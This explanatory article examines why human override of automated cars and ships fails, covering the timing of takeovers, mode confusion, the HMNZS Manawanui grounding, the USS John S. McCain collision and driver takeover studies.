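# When human override of autonomous vehicles and ships stops working

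## What must happen for a human command to take effect

An autonomous vehicle or ship steers, brakes or navigates for some or all of a journey without a person working the controls. Most still have a person in charge, whether a driver at the wheel, a ship's master on the bridge, or an operator at a desk many kilometres away. That person has nominal authority, the formal right and duty to command the machine. When the automation goes wrong, manufacturers and regulators generally count on the person to override it by giving a command that replaces or stops what it is doing.

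A person can have full authority over a machine without having effective control, which is the ability to change what the machine does in time to change the outcome. A driver who looks up half a second before a collision still has full legal authority over the car but can do almost nothing to change what happens. "Meaningful human control is not just a symbolic emergency button," the Norwegian safety researcher Gunhild Sætren said in Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*. According to Sætren, the person also needs an awareness of the situation, enough time and a genuine ability to intervene.

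### From warning to response

Human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people fail at safety-critical tasks, supplies the human half of the chain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022), divides an operator's action into detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, with coordination as a further function where several teams must act together. If any of these fails, the action fails. For a car or a ship, execution is only the midpoint, because the machine still has to do its part:

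1. The person notices that something is wrong, from an alarm or from the machine's behaviour. Some failures are silent and set off no alarm.
2. The person understands what the hazard is and what the automation is doing about it.
3. The person decides whether to brake, steer, stop the engines or leave the machine alone.
4. The person enters the command with a pedal, a wheel, a lever or a mouse.
5. The link carries the command. Inside a car this takes next to no time. From a remote desk the command crosses a mobile or satellite network, and the picture that prompted it has already crossed the same network the other way.
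6. The machine accepts the command.
7. The vehicle responds physically. A car's brakes bite within a fraction of a second, while a large ship carries on for a long way after an order to the engines or rudder.

Whether a vehicle or ship accepts a human command depends on rules that a designer wrote before the emergency. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built two such rules into a driving simulator. Under traded control, the automation steers until the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, which gives the driver full control of the steering. The automation starts to resume steering once the driver's torque has stayed below that threshold for more than a second. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel at the same time and the car follows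 the combined force, so a movement that would completely override the automation under traded control only partly determines the steering.

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which control mode a machine is in, and therefore about what must happen for a command to take effect. In 2024, the crew's steering orders aboard the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS *Manawanui* had no effect because the autopilot was still engaged.

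### The timing condition

Even if every step succeeds, the command has to take effect soon enough:

$$t_{notice}+t_{understand}+t_{decide}+t_{enter}+t_{link}+t_{accept}+t_{respond} < T_{budget}$$

The time budget runs from the alert to the last moment when the hazard can still be averted. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, instead measure it to the collision itself, so their budget also includes the time needed to brake or swerve. A seven-second budget therefore gives the human more time to respond under the first definition than under the second.

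An illustration with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. A remote driver is steering a car at 54 km/h, which is 15 metres per second, when a stationary obstacle comes into the camera's view 50 metres ahead. On a dry road the car can slow by 6 metres per second every second, so its braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{15^2}{2\times 6}=18.75\ \text{metres.}$$

Braking must begin within the first 31.25 metres, which the car covers in 2.08 seconds. The video takes 0.15 seconds to reach the remote driver, who needs 1.5 seconds to notice, understand, decide and press the pedal. The command takes 0.15 seconds to travel back, and the car needs 0.2 seconds to accept it and build up brake pressure. These delays total 2.0 seconds, so the car stops 1.25 metres short of the obstacle.

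If the link delay increases by half a second and everything else stays the same, including the remote driver's reaction time, the car hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. If instead the road is wet and the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, the braking distance grows to 28 metres and the time budget shrinks to 1.46 seconds, so the original 2.0 seconds is too long.

### Why averages mislead

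Suppose the remote driver's reaction time of 1.5 seconds is an average, with eight attempts in ten taking 1.2 seconds and the other two taking 2.7. That average is still short enough to stop in time on the dry road, but two attempts in ten end in a collision at about 51 km/h. A colleague who always took 1.55 seconds would be slower on average but would always stop in time.

Real drivers vary far more than this. Liang and colleagues cite a collection of 520 takeovers in which drivers needed between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds after the car's request to regain manual control, with a long tail of slow cases. The time available varies too, with speed, grip and visibility. What matters is therefore the probability that the time required exceeds the time available:

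$$P_t = P(T_{required} > T_{available})$$

Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe the same quantity for reactor operators, who must finish a task before undesired consequences occur. Analysts have usually used a single figure for the time required, such as the mean or the 95th percentile. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single figure can hide the risk from differences between crews, plant conditions and surroundings, so they use the full distributions instead.

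Being in time is not enough if the command is wrong. The NRC method gives the probability of failure in detection, understanding, decision or execution its own symbol, $P_c$, and combines the two:

$$P_{failure} = 1-(1-P_c)(1-P_t)$$

In the invented example $P_t$ is 0.2. If the remote driver also misreads the scene or presses the wrong control in one attempt out of twenty, the overall probability of failure is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.24$. This calculation treats the two kinds of failure as independent, which is an approximation, since a tired operator is likely to be both slower and more error-prone. For a vehicle, the calculation must also include the chance that the link drops or the machine does not carry out the command.

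### Human roles and levels of automation

The weakest steps depend on where the person sits. A driver in a car with automated functions has the controls within reach and the road in view. A backup driver rides in a test vehicle that is supposed to drive itself and takes over if it makes a mistake.

A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance, so every delay in the link adds directly to the time before a command takes effect. A remote assistant only gives information or advice to a vehicle that still drives itself, so delay usually matters less, but a wrong answer can matter a great deal.

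At sea, the master commands the ship. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) for a ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. People may supervise or control such a ship from a remote operations centre on shore.

For road vehicles, the engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels.

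| SAE level | Name | Who watches the road | Who acts when the automation reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Driver, continuously | Driver, possibly without any warning |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Automation | Driver, after a request to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | Automation, under set conditions | Automation |
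| 5 | Full driving automation | Automation, under all conditions | Automation |

George and colleagues note that most systems on sale are at Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes an "unsafe valley" between Levels 2 and 3, where the automation performs well enough that drivers are tempted to stop watching, although they still have to watch.

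The "set conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain. These are the conditions in which an automated function is designed to work, such as mapped city streets in clear weather. When the automation cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act physically, gives the example of a robot that is balancing or bearing a load. A car stopped in a motorway lane and a ship without propulsion near rocks are also unsafe.

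### Bainbridge's ironies

Better automation tends to slow down the human steps in the chain. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Manual skills decay without use, especially the sense of when and how hard to act, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may overcorrect like a beginner. Takeovers also usually happen because something has gone wrong, when the task requires more skill than normal operation.

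The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has to act on minimal information. Telling people to watch more closely does not help much, because vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automation can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

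Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Where people have to step in, they need regular practice, and the systems that need intervention least often may require the largest investment in training. Some of the plants Bainbridge had in mind gave an operator several minutes to work out what was happening. A driver on a motorway has seconds, so the argument applies more strongly to cars than to the slower emergencies at sea.

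### Meaningful human control, authority and ability

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36, and they find that it still has no universally accepted definition. One definition they cite requires that people be able to make informed choices in enough time to influence the system, which is close to the timing condition.

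Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the term "meaningful human control" a philosophical basis by setting two necessary conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", it must always be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. They argue that being "in the loop" is not sufficient, since a person who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on has neither the information nor the options to influence the process.

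Neither condition clearly requires that a person be able to take the wheel. An emergency brake that no driver could override might satisfy both. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021) introduced the narrower requirement of effective control in *Meaningful human control*, where they turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. One of these is that people have sufficient ability and authority to control the outcome.

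Flemisch and colleagues distinguish authority, ability, control and responsibility. Authority is what a person may do, and ability is the skill, information and time to do it. Control is actual influence on events, and responsibility is the duty to answer for them. A consistent design gives nobody more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A late override breaks this rule because the driver still has authority and responsibility but no longer has the ability to act.

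People may not notice when they lack control. George and colleagues put 24 drivers in a simulated car that held a constant 50 km/h and let them control only the steering. In every automated run, the car swerved without warning towards a motorcyclist. The researchers timed each driver from the start of the swerve to the first detectable response. They expected drivers who reacted slowly to report less control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings for "sufficient control". The drivers were 23 to 36 years old and all had ties to one university, and a correlation cannot show whether confidence delayed the response. The result is still a reason not to treat a driver's sense of control as evidence of actual control.

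### Designing for intervention

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) turns these concerns into requirements for designers. It says human control must be "effective rather than nominal", and it leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection, much as Bainbridge did. For slower hazards, it says a handover should give the person the machine's current state and task, the hazard, the system's limits, the available actions and the time remaining. It also calls for tests of takeover delay under realistic workload and communication conditions.

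*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) begins with the problems of the off switch. Some truck drivers turn off the emergency braking assistant when cars cut in from a slip road, to avoid unwanted braking, and then forget to turn it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which the assistant turns back on and signals that it is active. Herrmann uses "intervention" to mean a temporary change in the machine's behaviour that leaves the automation running in the background.

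Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they take. Pausing an automatic parking manoeuvre while children pass takes the least, temporarily taking over the steering takes more, and changing a threshold or rule takes more still. The controls must be as quick to reach as an emergency stop, and the interface must show when an intervention begins and ends and who has control. This last requirement matters a great deal because automation that resumes on its own can itself cause mode confusion if the person misses the signal.

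The proposal is based more on analysis than on trials. Herrmann concedes that no empirical study has yet derived such requirements and that nobody has built a complete interface of this kind. Laboratory tests are also difficult because the situations that call for an intervention are exceptional and hard to reproduce.

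## A ship that ignored its crew's steering orders: HMNZS Manawanui

Large ships carry a voyage data recorder, which stores the voices on the bridge and the ship's position, speed and control settings. On 5 October 2024, the recorder aboard HMNZS *Manawanui* captured an entire case of mode confusion.

*Manawanui* was a dive and survey ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy. With 75 people on board, it was mapping uncharted water off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, ahead of a Commonwealth heads of government meeting. Just before 18:18 it ran onto a reef at more than 10 knots, and it sank the next day. Everyone survived. The Navy's chief assembled a Court of Inquiry, which heard 64 witnesses. Its final report, the New Zealand Defence Force's (NZDF's) *Court of Inquiry*, describes the evening almost second by second.

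### From the first ignored order to the reef

The officer of the watch, who had charge of the ship, was switching between autopilot and manual control, which the Navy calls "in hand". According to the Court's reconstruction, the ship switched between them four times in the nine minutes up to 18:13:08. The last change put it in autopilot on a heading of 340 degrees, a little west of north, with the reef ahead.

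| Time | Event | Relative to first grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | Ship turns to 340°, in hand | 6 min 46 s before |
| 18:13:08 | Autopilot on | 4 min 51 s before |
| 18:14:47 | First order to turn to starboard; thrusters do not follow | 3 min 12 s before |
| 18:15:57 | Officer of the watch reports "no steering to starboard" | 2 min 2 s before |
| 18:16:43 | Order for astern thrust at 80% power | 1 min 16 s before |
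| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%; thrusters still drive ahead | 59 s before |
| 18:17:20 | Captain arrives on the bridge | 39 s before |
| 18:17:59 | First grounding, at about 10.7 knots | |
| 18:18:23 | Officer of the watch reports the engines shut down | 24 s after |
| 18:19:30 | Ship almost stationary on the reef | 1 min 31 s after |
| 18:27:40 | Crew switches the autopilot off | 9 min 41 s after |
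| 18:28:00 | Thrusters respond to orders again | 10 min 1 s after |

The first order to turn came 99 seconds after the autopilot went on. During that time the officer of the watch and his supervisor talked about machinery breakdown drills and getting the anchors ready. When the ship failed to turn, the officer spent 70 seconds asking for a sharper angle and more power before he told the supervisor that he had no steering. An alarm on the electronic chart began to sound during those 70 seconds, and nobody remarked on it. The captain, who had full authority over the ship, had been in her cabin reviewing the night's orders and had 39 seconds to act.

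There was probably still time to save the ship when the officer of the watch reported the problem. A little earlier, under manual steering, the ship seems to have turned from a roughly westerly course to 340 degrees in less than two minutes. When the crew later switched the autopilot off, the thrusters responded again within about 20 seconds. If the officer had switched to manual control at 18:15:57, he would have had about 100 seconds of working thrusters, and longer if he had also slowed down. This rough estimate leaves out the shape of the reef and a wind of 20 to 25 knots pushing the ship towards the shore.

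### Why ordering full astern made the ship go faster

*Manawanui* steered with two azimuth thrusters at the stern, which are propeller units that can rotate through a full circle. The crew turned the ship by pointing the thrusters, and stopped it by pointing them the other way and applying power. Every order therefore included a direction and an amount of power.

While the autopilot was on, it controlled the thrusters' direction, but the recorded figures suggest that the levers on the bridge still controlled their power. The Court could tell the ship was in autopilot because the port thruster stayed in line with the hull while the starboard one made small movements to hold the course. At 18:15:53, with both thrusters ordered to 90 degrees, the officer of the watch raised the power from about 50% to about 75%. The ordered angle had no effect, and the extra power pushed the ship along its existing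 course. The order for full astern then raised the thrusters to 100% power while they still pointed ahead, and the ship sped up from about 6 knots to 10.7, which roughly tripled its kinetic energy.

If the ship had responded to neither part of the order, it would have reached the reef later and more slowly. The partial response also made the failure more confusing, because the crew could hear and feel the engines responding to the levers. A minute before the grounding, the officer of the watch said, "It's on full astern and it's not stopping," which was correct as far as he could tell from the levers.

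After the first impact, the ship continued across the reef. NZDF's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) gave the distance it travelled as 635 metres, which the final report changed to 365 metres. The recorded positions of the first grounding and the stranding are about 310 metres apart in a straight line, which fits the later figure.

### Why the crew diagnosed a thruster failure

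From the bridge, a thruster held by the autopilot looks much the same as one with a broken steering mechanism, because in both cases the thruster points at a different angle from the one set on the lever. The crew also had reasons to be thinking about breakdowns. A thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day, and the two people in charge on the bridge had discussed breakdown drills three minutes earlier. Whether either influenced the diagnosis is unknown.

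The ship had a checklist for a thruster control failure, which is what the crew mistakenly thought had happened. The first step was to switch from autopilot to manual control, and this would have restored control even though the diagnosis was wrong. If that failed, the second step was to take all thrust off the affected thruster. That step alone would have stopped the ship from accelerating. It also makes sense in a real failure, because adding power to a thruster that points the wrong way makes things worse.

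They did not follow it because, according to the Court, they had lost awareness of the autopilot. If the officer of the watch believed he was already steering by hand, he would have thought he had already completed the step of switching to manual control. He and the supervisor improvised instead, trying the bow thruster, then the wind and current, then full astern. The crew had planned to practise engineering breakdowns between 11:00 and 12:00 that day, but the drills did not take place because the ship was too close to the reef.

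Time pressure may explain the first three minutes, but it is a weaker explanation for the nearly ten minutes that followed. By then others on the bridge had accepted the diagnosis. When the captain arrived, the officer of the watch told her that he had full astern on and the ship was not stopping, and everyone who joined them started from that account. The engine shutdown added to the confusion, since thrusters without power don't respond in any mode. Two officers who held valid endorsements for the ship came to the bridge, and one of them took over the thruster controls. Someone tried the backup controls. At 18:27:34, the recorder picked up a voice asking, "do you want to take it out of auto now?", and the autopilot was off six seconds later.

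### The twelve contributing factors

The Court separated the direct causes, without which the grounding would not have happened, from twelve factors that made it more likely. Of those twelve, training, supervision and procedures bear most directly on the failed override.

New Zealand naval officers are supposed to hold a "platform endorsement", which certifies that they understand a particular ship's systems and handling. None of the three people responsible for *Manawanui*'s safe navigation was properly qualified on the ship. The captain had commanded it since December 2022 without an endorsement. The supervisor had none either and had not finished the azimuth thruster courses. The officer of the watch held one, but the Court decided he was not eligible for it because he had not completed the required training. The Navy had never completed an authoritative list of the minimum qualifications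 for the ship, which helps explain these gaps.

The supervisor was on the bridge as a safety check on the officer of the watch, although nobody had clearly defined the role. The Court found that the supervisor did not understand the ship well enough to fill it. A second person can catch a mode error only if they know the modes better than the first person, or at least check them independently. The supervisor on *Manawanui* accepted the diagnosis and helped act on it.

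The chapter on survey procedures in the Navy's hydrographic manual was empty, other instructions contradicted one another, and no navigation plan for the survey was loaded in the electronic chart system. These gaps in orders and procedures better explain why the ship was heading for a reef than why it could not turn away. A good procedure existed for the thruster problem, but the crew did not use it.

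The other nine factors were these:

| Factor | What the Court found |
|---|---|
| Hydrographic planning | The officer running the survey was in the role for the first time, was not qualified for it and produced no written plan |
| Operational risk management | The crew did not sufficiently identify, discuss or reduce the risks of the survey |
| Force generation (preparing a ship and crew for a task) | The ship had not completed a "work-up", a programme of crew training, since it entered service |
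| Operational release | There was no evidence that the Navy had approved the ship for survey work |
| Violations | People broke existing orders, including those on navigation and endorsements |
| Haste | Time pressure affected the survey, and proper planning could have avoided it |
| Leadership | Those responsible for readiness, planning and risk assessment did them inadequately |
| Distraction | The supervisor raised a question with the officer of the watch when the ship was close to danger |
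| Hollowness | Staffing gaps across the Navy left a lean and inexperienced workforce |

When the Navy published the findings, its chief, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, described a gap between "work as imagined and work as done". According to NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), he also said that the fleet's ships differ from one another, so sailors have to learn new procedures each time they change ships.

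### Was it human error?

The Court called the direct cause "a series of human errors", and some evidence supports this. The officer of the watch had been changing modes all evening, so he evidently knew how. The written drill began with the right step. The Court also found no evidence of a loss of power or a steering failure, so the equipment worked as designed.

But equipment can work as designed and still be badly designed. The Court defined a direct cause as something "but for which the accident would not have occurred", and the controls arguably meet that definition as well. If a hard movement of the thruster levers had overridden the autopilot, as a light torque on the wheel did in George and colleagues' driving simulator, the first order at 18:14:47 would have turned the ship. On *Manawanui*, the autopilot stayed on even when both thrusters were ordered to full power at a right angle.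 Switching it off required a separate button, which is marked in a photograph of the bridge that gCaptain published.

A separate button for disengaging the autopilot prevents the crew from doing so accidentally. If moving a lever were enough, someone could bump one, and the crew might not notice that nobody was steering. Even with a separate button, the console could sound an alarm when the levers and thrusters disagree for more than a few seconds, or reject power commands from the levers while it is ignoring their direction commands. None of the inquiry's twelve factors concerns the design of the controls, and neither do the areas in which the Navy summarised the recommendations. This is a weakness in the inquiry. Training can make mode confusion rarer, but an officer who changes modes four times in nine minutes will sooner or later lose track, and the console then has to make the mistake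 obvious. This mistake was apparently not obvious, since a growing group of people, some of them properly trained on the ship, took ten minutes to find it.

Other investigations have found fault with control panels. The US Coast Guard issued an alert, reprinted in Professional Mariner's *Safety alert*, after a transfer of propulsion control failed and a ship moving at 12 knots struck a fixed object. The ship had three propulsion modes and three identical panels, on which every button had the same size, colour and indicator light, whatever its importance.

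New Zealand's legal response has so far focused on individuals, with three officers facing charges since March 2026, as reported in PINA's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other Navy officers charged over sinking* (2026). The charge sheet alleges that the officer of the watch turned the ship towards the reef at about 18:13, two minutes later than in the Court of Inquiry's timeline, and failed to disengage the autopilot in time. It also alleges that the supervisor failed to supervise him properly, and that the captain was absent from the bridge within a nautical mile of a known reef and failed to ensure a proper plan for the survey's risks. None of the three had entered a plea when the charges were laid, but the captain's lawyer said the captain would defend hers.

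### USS John S. McCain

Seven years earlier, on 21 August 2017, the crew of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* also believed that they had lost steering. While overtaking a tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in the Singapore Strait, the destroyer turned across the tanker's path and the two collided, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that steering had been available the whole time (*Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, 2019).

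The helmsman was struggling to handle both the steering and the engines in a current, so the captain ordered the crew to move the engine controls to a neighbouring station, the lee helm. At 05:20:39, according to the NTSB timeline in Professional Mariner, they accidentally moved the steering there as well, and the helmsman's wheel stopped having any effect. He had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current, and when the rudder returned to the centre, the ship began to swing left.

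The crew's attempts to deal with this made it worse. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the transfer had also uncoupled the two throttles. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* describes how the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, so the right one pushed the ship further to the left. Sailors at an emergency steering position in the stern then took control, not knowing that their station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder. The collision happened at 05:24, a little over three minutes after the steering transfer.

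The board found that the crew could have pressed an emergency button to return steering to the main console, according to PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. Doing so would probably have prevented the collision. The crew had time, since the board estimated that even 30 seconds before impact the destroyer could still have avoided the tanker, as Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’* reports.

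The *McCain* case closely resembles *Manawanui*'s. In both, the machinery worked, and for about three minutes a single action would have restored control. Both crews thought something had broken, and their efforts to fix it brought the ship closer to the hazard. Knowledge of one type of ship also failed to carry over to another. The *McCain*'s lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console.

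But the two crews made different mistakes. The *Manawanui*'s crew thought they were steering when the autopilot was, while the *McCain*'s crew had no autopilot overruling them and was wrong about which station had control. More automation might have helped on the *McCain*. Its captain distrusted the touch-screen steering system, which had produced a stream of mostly false alarms, and gCaptain reports that he often ordered it to run in a backup manual mode. That mode lacked the safeguard that stopped one station from taking the steering without the other's agreement. The NTSB recommended that the Navy keep such ships in the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. It also found that the *McCain*'s watchstanders were acutely tired, whereas the New Zealand Court ruled out fatigue as a factor in the *Manawanui*'s grounding.

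The investigators also treated human error differently. The NTSB named the US Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause and found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's mistakes more likely. It recommended that the Navy apply an established standard for user-centred design of marine controls when it modernises steering systems. The New Zealand inquiry would have been stronger if it had examined whether the design of *Manawanui*'s console made the crew's mistakes more likely.

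### What crewed ships can show about autonomous ones

Neither ship was a MASS under the International Maritime Organization (IMO) definition. *Manawanui*'s autopilot held a course but could not steer around a reef on its own, and both ships had full crews and always had people on the bridge. The accidents don't show how often an autonomous ship would fail or how well its software would navigate.

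The *Manawanui* case is useful because so much else in the chain from warning to response was in place. The people giving the orders were at the controls, had clear authority and did not depend on a satellite link that could delay them. They noticed within a minute or two that the ship was not obeying. Control failed because the ship was not in a state to accept their commands and nobody realised it, and that was enough to use up all the time available to respond. A rule that people must be able to override the automation, like the one in the IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships, does not protect anyone if the people in control cannot tell which mode the ship is in. An autonomous ship with a remote operations centre is likely to have more modes than *Manawanui* had, and more places from which someone can take control.

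Civil ships have had similar accidents. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) examined the grounding of the ferry *Aratere* in June 2024, fifteen weeks before *Manawanui* was lost. The ferry made an unintended turn towards the shore on autopilot, and the crew could not regain control of the steering. The operator had recently upgraded the steering system without fully identifying how the new one differed from the old, and the sea trials and training had been inadequate.

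In March 2024 the supply vessel *Jack Edwards* was entering a channel off Guyana when a mate went to a second console on the bridge to start the thrusters. Control of steering and propulsion shifted to that console, and the mate at the main console kept ordering right rudder while the ship turned left. The ship also had a real steering fault, which could easily have hidden the cause, but the master guessed what had happened and pressed the emergency takeover button. Control returned after 57 seconds. By then the ship was crossing in front of an outbound cargo vessel, which hit it about a minute later. NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C* (2025) describes the case.

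## How quickly drivers can take over when a car asks

Drivers get far less time to regain control than the roughly three minutes that the crews of *Manawanui* and *John S. McCain* had. Liang and colleagues note that Mercedes-Benz allows ten seconds. Its drivers do get an explicit request to take over, though, which neither crew received.

In a Level 3 car, the driver may be reading or watching a film when the car asks them to take over, so they have to turn their attention to the road as well as take the controls. Crashes in which the automation fails without asking for help, such as those involving Uber and Tesla cars, are a separate problem.

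### The standard takeover experiment

Liang and colleagues ran a typical experiment at Delft University of Technology, with 57 drivers in a stationary simulator. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task, pressing a button when a moving blue box returned to an earlier position. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" A collision blocked the lane seven seconds ahead, about 194 metres away. The driver had to stop the task, change lanes, pass the collision and return to the original lane.

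Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of task difficulty. The researchers timed the response and judged its quality by the closest approach to a collision, the hardest braking and the largest steering movement. They also asked drivers how risky the takeover felt and how much time they would have liked. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. Drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds to take over.

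### When to stop the clock

Takeover times from different studies are often not comparable, because researchers stop the clock at different moments.

| End point | How researchers detect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical readiness | Hands on the wheel, or a press of a takeover button | The driver may not have looked at the road yet |
| First deliberate input | Typically a steering angle above 2 degrees, or the brake pedal more than 10% down | The input may be the wrong one |
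| Stable driving | The driver has finished the manoeuvre and the car has settled | Whether the driver started late or handled the car badly |

Two recent experiments, *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* and *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), measured takeover time up to a button press. Liang and colleagues measured it up to the driver's first deliberate response, and also recorded when the driver had changed lane or finished braking, whichever came first. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* examines how long drivers take to stabilise the car after the takeover.

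The choice of what to time can hide the effect researchers are looking for. The time people need to get their hands back on the wheel hardly changes from one situation to another, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which other activities did not significantly delay drivers' hands but did make their driving worse after the takeover. Researchers who timed only the hands would have concluded that reading or watching videos did no harm.

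### What the 2025 review found

The broadest recent survey, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, *Human Factors*, 2026; preprint 2025), reviewed 100 articles. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. It gives an average of 2.72 seconds for a collection of 520 takeovers, with times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Those two extremes are study averages, so individual drivers must vary even more.

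The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time. Some make the task harder, such as traffic, weather and road layout, while others affect the driver's ability to do it, such as fatigue, experience and trust in the automation. Their effects are difficult to separate. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, and older drivers were about as fast. But Li and colleagues found that among drivers who had been reading, older ones took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61 seconds.

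The time budget is one of the 23 factors. Drivers tested by Wu and colleagues took an average of 2.07 seconds to take over when they were allowed three seconds, and 3.47 seconds when they were allowed eleven. Drivers use some of the extra time they are given, so an average from an experiment that allowed seven seconds does not show how fast the same drivers would be with ten or fifteen.

The studies in Liang and colleagues' review recommend time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, the takeover uses 2.65 seconds and leaves 6 seconds to deal with the hazard. The recommendations differ partly because the studies had different goals. In one experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15 because it felt more comfortable, while researchers who also valued efficiency found 10 seconds acceptable. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

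The reviewers propose an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer. They expect outcomes to improve as the budget grows, then decline slowly once it becomes too long. They have only sketched this curve and call for experiments to measure it. The car would also need to reliably predict the driver's response before issuing the request.

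### How slow drivers can be

Researchers working for the Department for Transport gave 97 drivers up to 30 seconds to take over in motorway simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. An experiment that allows only seven seconds reveals little about drivers who need fifteen. After two to four minutes of automated driving, the car asked the driver to take over because roadworks lay ahead or a traffic jam had cleared. Until then the drivers had played Tetris on a phone, watched a film on a phone in a cradle, read a magazine, done a puzzle, drunk water, pretended to eat popcorn or just sat there. The researchers asked them to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe.

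At UCL, timing stopped when the driver used the wheel or pedals. At Loughborough, the driver had to say "Ready to drive", after which a researcher handed over control. Average times ranged from 3.1 seconds with no other activity to 5.3 seconds after playing on a phone, and individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds. Some delays had trivial causes, such as putting the cap back on a pen. Long responses tended to come from the same people across different activities, which suggests that some drivers will be slow on most journeys.

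None of these drivers faced an immediate hazard. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 drivers in a much harder situation, adapted from an earlier study because it split drivers roughly evenly between success and failure. The drivers read a scrolling text for about six minutes while the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. The vehicle in front then moved left, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, and the car asked the driver to take over. Two other cars were approaching in the left-hand lane at 120 km/h.

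Fifty of the 113 drivers, or 44%, had a collision. The failure rate may have been slightly higher, because the researchers had excluded five other drivers, some for technical problems and some for losing control, swerving into the emergency lane or not responding at all.

### Why a quick takeover can be a bad one

Most of the drivers who failed in that experiment hit the first of the two cars coming up in the next lane, not the stationary vehicle. Drivers had enough time to stop, since the obstacle was 244 metres away when the request came. A driver who started braking three seconds after the request could have stopped in time by decelerating at about 3.1 metres per second squared, roughly half of what a car can manage on a dry road. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot and let both cars go by.

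The first fast car was visible in the mirror when the takeover request came, but three seconds later it was in the blind spot. A driver who grabbed the wheel before checking the mirror could easily have missed it. Drivers who avoided a collision remembered the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles somewhat better than those who didn't. More time would help drivers who grab the wheel first only if they used it to look around.

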